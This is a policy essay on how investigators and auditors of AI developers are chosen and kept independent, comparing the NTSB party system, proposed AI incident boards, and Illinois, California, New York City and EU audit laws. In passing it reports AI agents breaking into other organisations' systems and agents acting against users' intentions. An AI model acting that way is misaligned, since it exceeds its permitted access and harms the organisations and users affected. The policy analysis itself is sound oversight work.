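Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may come from the same party, and at least three must have expertise in a field such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering. The chair needs a separate Senate vote, according to the NTSB. The statute allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Airlines and manufacturers can lobby over these appointments but have no formal role in them.

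The Board's investigators can enter an accident site, inspect a company's records and facilities, and take away wreckage to test it. They can also subpoena documents and testimony, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas.

However, the Board can't write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, and the secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department. The National Academies explain that in aviation, the FAA decides what corrective action to order. One advantage of this arrangement is that the Board has no rules of its own to defend after a crash. The disadvantage is that its recommendations can take decades to become law. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the Board called for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress required such systems on many main lines only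 in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

### How the party system works

The Board has a few hundred employees, who can't know every aircraft as well as the people who built it. It therefore uses the party system, under which manufacturers, operators and others take part in an investigation as technical participants. A typical aviation case runs as follows:

1. The Board's investigator-in-charge decides who may join. An organisation qualifies if its people, products or activities were involved and it can supply useful technical experts. The FAA has a right to take part, but everyone else needs the Board's permission.
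2. Each party agrees in writing to work under the Board's direction. It may not send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people with claims. Bereaved families can't join either, although the Board briefs them.
3. The parties' experts join groups that study subjects such as the engines, the flight recorders or the weather. A Board employee leads each group. The experts examine wreckage, attend interviews and help to establish the facts. They have to share what they know with the Board, and they may not release information about the investigation without its permission.
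4. The Board's own staff write the analysis and propose a probable cause. Parties may submit their own proposed findings, which the Board publishes, but they don't take part in drafting the analysis.
5. The Board's members discuss the draft at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations.

This arrangement uses insiders to raise the chance of finding a fault, but someone else decides whether to report it. The crash of USAir Flight 427, which killed 132 people near Pittsburgh in 1994, tested the arrangement severely. Boeing argued that the pilots had probably caused the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the 737's rudder. After more than four years, the Board concluded that the rudder had most likely jammed and then moved in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. Boeing's engineers had helped with the investigation but couldn't prevent a finding against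 the company's design.

The Board can also expel a party from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California, after the company publicly released details and blamed the driver. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The Board kept its powers and continued without the company, and its 2020 report criticised both the driver and Tesla's Autopilot system. By contrast, an AI evaluator who falls out with a developer today loses access to the evidence.

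### RAND's criticism and the Board's answer

A company that helps to explain a crash may later have to pay damages for it. Critics in the 1990s thought this gave companies too strong a motive to mislead the Board, and its chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from the research institute RAND. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) described conflicts of interest that could damage, or appear to damage, the integrity of an investigation. The Los Angeles Times (1999) pointed out that taking part can help an airline prepare its defence against lawsuits from victims' families, whose lawyers don't get the same head start.

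A party can also withhold important information. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747. The Board learned only in 1999 of a 1980 study in which Boeing had examined heat in the fuel tanks of military 747s. Whether or not Boeing withheld it deliberately, the Board's subpoena power was little help, because investigators can't demand a document by name if they don't know it exists.

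Defenders of the party system replied that everyone involved has a conflict of interest (Salon, 1999). An airline would like the manufacturer to take the blame, the manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will resist that, so each has a reason to expose what another hides. This argument is good in cases like Flight 427, where the parties openly disagreed, but weaker if only one party understands the technology or if all of them would benefit from the same explanation.

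RAND judged that the party system works well under most circumstances and recommended strengthening it. It was more worried that poor training, equipment and facilities were threatening the Board's ability to lead investigations. Its view of the party system was an expert judgement, since it had no comparable crash investigations without parties.

The Board kept the party system and its standard defence that companies help gather facts while Board staff draw the conclusions. It made a more visible change to training by opening its own academy in Virginia in 2003. But the Congressional Research Service (2006) still described the Board as heavily reliant on experts from organisations with a stake in the outcome. The Service also reported concerns that industry lobbied Board officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the Board to get more of its expertise from government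 laboratories and universities.

### When the law and the practice differ

An official with legal protection may still lose her job for displeasing someone powerful. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term, the rules for dismissal and limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often each country's governor actually changed.

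In industrial countries, central banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, but central banks that replaced their governors more often tended to have higher inflation. In Argentina, for example, governors lasted about a year on average, although their legal term was four years. Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because high inflation can itself get a governor dismissed, and a governor who does whatever the government wants may stay for decades.

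Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies and those in strong European networks of regulators could be more independent than their statutes suggested. The sample is small, and independence in practice is hard to score.

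Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable conclusion about statutes in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). In a larger group of regulators, those with more legal independence were also more independent of politicians in practice. These studies are compatible if a statute helps mainly where politicians expect ignoring it to harm them. Someone judging a proposed AI board should therefore ask both what the law says about a member's term and what would happen to a president who dismissed the member early.

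### Two dismissals and a Supreme Court ruling

NTSB members' jobs have recently become much less secure. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat. On March 6, 2026 he dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican whose term ran until 2029. Inman said he was given no reason, according to AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026), which noted that early removals are rare. The White House then alleged misconduct. Inman denied it and called his dismissal "a political hit job," according to Transport Topics' *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*.

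The public evidence doesn't show which account of Inman's dismissal is right, or that either dismissal changed a finding. Career staff still investigate the accidents and draft the reports. But the dismissals left the Board with three members, the minimum it needs to vote, while it was working on more than 1,000 cases. The Senate had just confirmed a fourth member, John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive. He brings industry experience to a position with a vote on probable cause, a vote that companies don't get under the party system.

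The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much easier to defend. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Trump's dismissal of members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss them. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected members of many independent agencies. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the only exception the Court kept from that precedent is for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power." In a separate case, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her post while she challenges her removal.

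It is unclear whether the NTSB fits the exception. The Board doesn't regulate anyone, which suggests it does. But it can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. A court could easily call either of those an executive power.

The ruling also weakens the limit on members from one party. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described the ruling as effectively ending the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. A limit of three members from one party doesn't require a president to keep any from the other, so he can dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty.

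In the earlier model of an auditor who fears losing a client, *d* was the added chance of dismissal after an adverse report. The NTSB's statute keeps *d* at zero for airlines and manufacturers, which can't dismiss board members, but it no longer clearly protects members from dismissal by the president. This is still much better than letting the company under investigation decide on dismissals, unless the company can persuade the president to dismiss members on its behalf.

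### Who can investigate an AI incident

No American body appears to have comparable powers to find out why an AI system caused an incident. The NTSB can investigate AI involved in a transport accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Board examined how the software had repeatedly misclassified her. It criticised both Uber's safety practices and the federal road safety regulator, which is part of the Department of Transportation, as the Board itself was until 1975. But the NTSB has no authority to investigate an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers.

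Other bodies can compel evidence for different purposes. California can seek OpenAI's records through its lawsuit, but it aims to win the case, and a settlement could leave much of the evidence private. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies. Such inquiries can be tough, but committees have few engineers, and their leadership and priorities change with elections.

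An investigator also has to learn that an incident happened. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who were promoting a bill on outside verification, argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered last summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet about them. Hugging Face's own security team did notice the attack on its systems, but Anthropic didn't discover that its models had broken into three companies until it reviewed its records months later. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. The company learned of it in August and told the government on September 10 by writing to a general email inbox.

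The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems after an incident. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill therefore would not cover the best-known case, the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

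### The board that DHS dismissed

The closest American precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS set up in 2022 under an order from President Biden. The board had no subpoena power, and its members came from government and industry and served part time. Unlike the parties to an NTSB investigation, the industry members helped reach its conclusions.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, objected that outsiders couldn't see how the department chose members or when members had to stand aside. He warned that company executives might seek favour with officials to get a seat, and then investigate their competitors (MeriTalk, *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*). He thought this could also discourage companies from cooperating. The board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service gives some support to both sides of the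 argument over industry members. The report severely criticised Microsoft's security, so having industry members didn't stop the board from being critical. But Microsoft's competitors stood to benefit from that criticism, and the board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, had to stand aside from the review.

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law, but Congress didn't pass it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the board and of DHS's other advisory committees. The board had been examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. Four Democratic senators asked for the board to be reestablished, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. A statute would have made it harder to end an inquiry by dismissing everyone at once, though it wouldn't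 have guaranteed the members' jobs.

### Two proposals for an AI incident board

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that closely follows the NTSB model. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board would study attacks, near misses and failures by federal regulators. It would run a voluntary system for anonymised reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

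On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend federal and private networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describe its main terms.

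| Question | NTSB | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it sit? | Outside every department | An independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Who belongs to it? | Five members, Senate approval, at most three from one party | Same | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| What does it investigate? | Every civil aviation accident, and significant accidents in other transport | Major hacks, especially those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Major cyber incidents, including some linked to AI, if a majority votes to open a case |
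| Can it compel evidence? | Yes, by subpoena and entry | Yes, by subpoena | The bill sets rules on access to information |
| Can it regulate or punish? | No | No | No |

The ROOT CAUSE Act has bipartisan support, but its choice of CISA to host the board repeats the problem that Congress fixed in 1974. If an AI agent broke into a federal network that CISA helps to protect, the board might have to criticise its own host. CISA also relies on companies to share information voluntarily, so it may not want to antagonise them. It has also lost about 1,000 workers (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). A bill from Senator Mark Warner's office has a similar weakness. It would put an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), which also houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The board might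 need to question CAISI's work.

Both investigation bills concentrate on hacking. An agent that deceived its developer without breaking into anything would probably fall outside them, and so might a model that gave someone dangerous help with biology. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify under Markey's bill unless the bill's board treated a company that hosts AI models as important enough or classed the attack as a near miss.

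### Experts and secrets

Few people could staff such a board. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. If ten specialists spent three months on each incident, investigating all 44 would take 110 person-years (44 × 10 × 0.25). A board that investigated only four a year would need ten specialists, and hiring that many seems achievable even though the board would have to compete with the developers' salaries.

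Under the party system, a developer's engineers could help reconstruct what an agent did, in groups led by the board's staff, while the board alone wrote the analysis. The victim of the attack should take part too, since it has no reason to protect the developer. But an AI case may lack the balance of interests that helps in aviation, because the developer may be the only company that understands how the model was trained. The board would therefore need some experts from elsewhere, and government laboratories are the obvious source because many of their staff already have security clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

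Investigators would also need powers suited to AI. METR's proposal includes searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour and, for the most thorough inquiries, removing parts of the data and measuring the effect. A right to enter a building would do little to make this work possible. The law would have to make developers preserve the model version, its logs and its training records after an incident, and supply the computing power to study them. It should also require developers to keep adequate logs before any incident occurs. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, Boeing couldn't give the NTSB a record of its employees removing and refitting the panel, and said no such record existed.

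Aviation law offers a reasonable compromise for developers, who will object that a board could leak their secrets. The NTSB may disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it normally has to notify the company first and let it comment. The NTSB makes the final decision on publication, whereas OpenAI made it under the terms METR accepted. An AI board might still need to keep some details from the public, such as a weakness that attackers could exploit, and could put them in a classified annex for Congress.

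Companies may also say less if their words can cost them money in court. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Markey's board would not assign legal fault, but a claimant's lawyer could still quote its report, so the bill would need an explicit bar to give companies the same assurance. Victims would still need access to the underlying facts, or the board could protect developers from legitimate claims.

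### Political control

A president could protect a favored developer by dismissing board members who opened an awkward case, or target another developer by demanding an investigation. After *Slaughter*, fixed terms and a limit on how many members come from one party may not prevent either. Markey's board might fit the Court's exception because it would have no power to regulate, but its subpoena power makes that uncertain, as it does for the NTSB.

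Other rules could protect the work without protecting anyone's job. The most useful would be a duty to investigate. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, so its members can't choose to ignore one. The ROOT CAUSE board could avoid an awkward case by failing to reach a majority. Congress could require an investigation whenever, for example, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and causes damage above a set amount. It could also require the board to publish its staff's factual report by a deadline, even if the members disagreed about the cause or the president had left the board's seats empty.

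The board can fulfill a duty to investigate only if it has enough money, and a hostile administration or Congress could cut its budget. Congress could also place the board in the legislative branch alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. That might invite a different legal challenge, over whether an arm of Congress may use such powers against private companies.

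None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not enacted before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the prospects of Markey's bill in Congress, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If it became law soon, Trump would also nominate the board's first members.

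## What AI laws and standards say about choosing auditors

Congress has not created an AI incident board, but several legislatures have dealt with routine audits, and Illinois has gone furthest. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

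### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. These developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls.

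The Act lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. It bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the findings. In the earlier client-loss example, the auditor who earned a flat fee and gained by hiding a fault would pass both tests. The Act sets no minimum term for auditors and doesn't stop a developer from replacing one after a harsh report, so an auditor has to worry every year about losing the client.

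It's also unclear what the ban on financial interests covers, because the Act doesn't define the term. Goodfire presumably couldn't audit Anthropic, because Anthropic owns shares in it. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, is a harder case. It earns money from Anthropic's success, which looks like a financial interest in the ordinary sense, but a lawyer could argue that the term covers only investments such as shares and loans.

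The ban applies to the auditing organisation and doesn't mention its staff. The auditor's report has to list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic employee who still held Anthropic shares could therefore apparently help to audit the company, as long as the report disclosed the shares. The Act also has no cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

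Despite these gaps, the audit covers more than most current evaluations do. The part of the Act that the auditor checks also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or about how they follow their frameworks. An auditor could therefore report that a company had claimed to run a safety test that it had skipped. None of OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators is mainly about checking whether the company's claims are true.

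Each developer writes its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including model theft and risks from models used only internally, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer that promises to stop a release when a model gives any meaningful help with a biological weapon and one that promises only to hold a meeting about it can both pass the audit by doing what they promised. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different part of the Act, so the required audit doesn't directly cover it.

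### What Illinois will see of the audit

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. A ban on notes would make it difficult for auditors to compare documents they read on different days, but would also make leaks less likely.

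The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. These terms are better for readers than those of last summer's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, which prevented evaluators from disclosing that the company had removed material. If developers leave the auditors' names in the published reports, researchers could follow where those auditors work next.

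However, the Act gives the state only the redacted report. The attorney general might obtain the full version in an investigation, since the Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests. But officials checking whether a routine redaction was justified would first have to rely on the developer's description of it.

The Act also sets no deadline for completing the audit. It requires the developer to hire an auditor each year and to publish the report soon after receiving it, so a slow audit could leave the public without a report for a long time.

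Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, The X Radio reported. $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and trivial for the largest developers. The Act doesn't create a licence for auditors or a body to inspect their work. An auditor that does poor work may lose its reputation or be sued, but nobody is responsible for repeating a sample of its work.

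According to The X Radio, lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified who could qualify as an auditor, what an audit should include and how developers could protect proprietary information. Anthropic, which the law would cover, therefore had some influence over the definition of a suitable auditor. Companies commonly comment on bills that affect them, and Anthropic's advice may well have improved this one.

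From 2027, the Act will also require privately held developers to give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the previous five years. This would not have settled the argument over METR's donors, because the Moskovitz foundation reportedly owns at most 0.8% of Anthropic.

### California's registry and approved verifiers

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive described as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs for its AI systems to comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of a 2025 version that the state was preparing in case later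 laws required such audits. Industry associations opposed that version.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has more detailed rules than Illinois. They bar an auditor from any audit in which it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count. An auditor may not assess a system it helped design or operate for the company. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

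For example, an engineer who ran OpenAI's safety testing until March 2029 couldn't work on an audit of that testing in December 2029, but she could from April 2030. Someone who left OpenAI's sales department in November 2029 might be able to join the December audit if she had no other ties that made her less independent. The rule keeps former employees from judging their own recent work.

California's rules on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited are weaker than legislators first proposed. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added amendments to "further restrict the revolving door." The final law prohibits auditors from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit,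 so they can apply as soon as it ends. Dropping the 12-month ban may make little difference, since cooling-off periods do little to reduce the temptation to favor a possible future employer during the audit.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This saves accountants from following two sets of rules, and their profession has more experience with conflicts of interest than AI evaluators do. But the exemption means a large accounting firm and a small evaluation nonprofit may have to follow different rules when they audit the same developer.

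California's checks on auditors depend mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do. The state agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. But the agency doesn't have to inspect audits routinely, and an auditor's client is unlikely to complain that an audit was too lenient. The auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years, so an investigator could at least reconstruct a suspicious audit.

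AB 1405 also requires each audit report to describe any important gaps in evidence or access and any part of the agreed scope that the auditor failed to assess. But the auditor gives this report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it, so a finding that the company withheld records could stay between the company and the auditor.

### A list of approved organisations

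The second California law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, and consider whether applicants have enough expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The state will also develop procedures for ending a designation because of conflicts, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

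An approved list can do some good even if companies choose from it. Suppose five auditors would find and report 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 20% of faults, and a company with something to hide always chooses the weakest. If the state removes only the 20% auditor, the company has to choose the 50% one, and the public learns of two and a half times as many of its faults. Choosing one of the remaining four at random would raise the share reported to 65% on average. The state can therefore get much of the benefit of random selection by excluding bad auditors, provided it can recognise them.

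Early versions of SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger reason to use an approved organisation. At first, certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later version replaced that defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing would have had to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

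Without that legal protection, fewer companies may get an assessment, since the law explicitly makes assessment voluntary. But the protection would also have made a lenient verifier more valuable. If certification saved a company $50 million in expected legal costs, the company would have had a large incentive to choose the verifier most likely to grant it, and verifiers would have known this. The final version probably leads to fewer assessments but puts less pressure on verifiers to be lenient.

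Developers' staff will still have input on the rules, because the state must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competing companies may disagree about who would make a good auditor, which helps, but all of them would save money if the criteria were easy to meet. An earlier version of the bill would have given the work to a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gives it to the existing Government Operations Agency.

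### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. Under that template, developers disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a developer that used none can report that.

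OpenAI supports the template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If other states copied the version without audits, developers would publish more documents, but no additional outsiders would check them.

Congress has not settled the question. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Its first part deals with the governance of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act is a separate proposal. Illinois already lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law's requirements, including its independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent. Congress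 could still override the state laws with a weaker rule.

The White House accord is less demanding than the Illinois law because its signatories can use either an auditor or an evaluator. A company could keep its promise by letting an evaluator test one model for a week, without anyone checking whether the company followed its own safety rules. The accord also lets the company choose the evaluator.

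The pooled or government funding in Anthropic's policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would change who pays evaluators but not necessarily who selects them.

### The European Commission's power to appoint

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It can do this when the documents a developer has supplied aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

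Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel of up to 60 people that advises the Commission's AI Office. The Commission chooses the panel's members for renewable two-year terms, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel can also alert the AI Office to a risk, which may lead to an evaluation. An expert can't lose this role at a developer's request, but she still has other incentives, since the Commission could decline to renew her term or she could hope for a job at the company.

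The Commission can also appoint independent experts from outside the panel, but it will probably face the same shortage of qualified people without industry ties as everyone else.

Article 92 also doesn't provide for regular audits. The Commission has held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but the article doesn't require it to evaluate each developer every year or to publish what it finds. These experts might never evaluate a developer whose paperwork looks complete. The power is therefore more useful as a threat than as a regular check. An auditor hired by a company may be more careful if the Commission could send its own team next month, just as accounting firms seem to improve when inspectors can check their work.

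Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, developers promise to use independent evaluators for ordinary evaluations of models that pose systemic risks, meaning dangers that could spread widely through society or the economy. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

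The exception for a failed search is reasonable when there are so few evaluators, but that depends on the terms the company offers them. A company that allowed four days of access and insisted on approving the report might find that every good evaluator turned it down. The AI Office would need to examine those terms, not only whether the company had advertised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Even the developers that signed choose their own evaluators.

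### Standards without a statute

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio reported that OpenAI had given it too little time, asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers be more cautious about a report by an evaluator that depends on free access from the developer, but they may not know how much to discount the findings. If a report discloses that the developer supplied $400,000 in computing credits, for example, readers still can't tell whether the credits softened its findings.

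In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues go further. They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and limit how much an auditing firm may depend on one client. The limit on dependence is especially useful because it reduces what an auditor stands to lose, but new auditors would find it hard to meet because there are only a few developers to audit.

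There is a good case for not banning everyone with a tie to the industry. A junior analyst who invests in a fund that holds some of a developer's shares has little to gain from a favourable report and little influence over its conclusions, whereas the lead auditor signs them. Excluding every former employee would also remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. A former employee of one developer may be a fine auditor for another if she has sold her shares and the two companies have no relationship that could affect her judgement. The danger of a narrow ban is that even a team whose leader has no financial ties can share an outlook or defer to a colleague who owns shares.

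Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors," modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. None of the American state laws creates such a body. The paper also suggests that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive the full audit report. That would fill a gap in Illinois, where regulators routinely get only the redacted version.

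The paper leaves it to the AI evaluation field to create an accreditation programme, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Established evaluators know what good work looks like, but they might also set requirements that suit their own methods and keep out competitors. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which examine AI developers. It states that listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, so its recommendations can't be taken as those organisations' official positions. A board with a majority of members from outside the field could reduce the conflict while keeping the evaluators' advice.

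### Hiring software in New York City

Lawmakers can learn how some of these rules might work from older laws that let companies choose their auditors but require the auditors to pass a formal independence test. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias in the year before they use it. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Enforcement began in July 2023.

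The city's rules disqualify an auditor who has helped use, develop or distribute the software. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor, there is no cooling-off period, and no public body licenses the auditors.

Most of the audit is simple arithmetic. If software selects 40% of male applicants for an interview and 30% of female applicants, the auditor divides 30 by 40 to get an impact ratio of 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so it puts pressure on employers mainly by making them publish the number.

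Compliance appears to have been very poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used any hiring software, and the city's rules cover only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers can judge for themselves whether their software does this, and outsiders can't easily check.

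New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law in a December 2025 audit. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line about the law also failed to reach the right place, so an applicant who suspected that biased software had rejected her would have had trouble reporting it.

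This evidence shows little about whether the auditors were lenient, and they may have calculated every ratio honestly. The law mainly failed before the audit stage, because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them and the city rarely challenged them. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It found that the law had also left key terms unclear, including what made an auditor independent, so auditors and their clients had to work out much of the regime for themselves.

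Selective publication could also make the few available reports misleading. Suppose 100 employers have audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If one in ten of those 40 publishes the result, along with half of the other 60, the public sees 34 reports, four of which show a ratio below 0.8. Readers would think that about 12% of the software had a problem when the true figure was 40%. Rules about the auditor's shareholdings or past employment would not correct this.

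Illinois should do better in one respect, because it will probably have only a few companies to supervise, and a well-known developer with billions in revenue can't easily claim that it went unnoticed. But the attorney general will still need people to read the reports and question the redactions.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison to Illinois, as Cooley (2026) also observed. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The company chooses and pays for the auditor. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints about illegal content and assessing risks to users.

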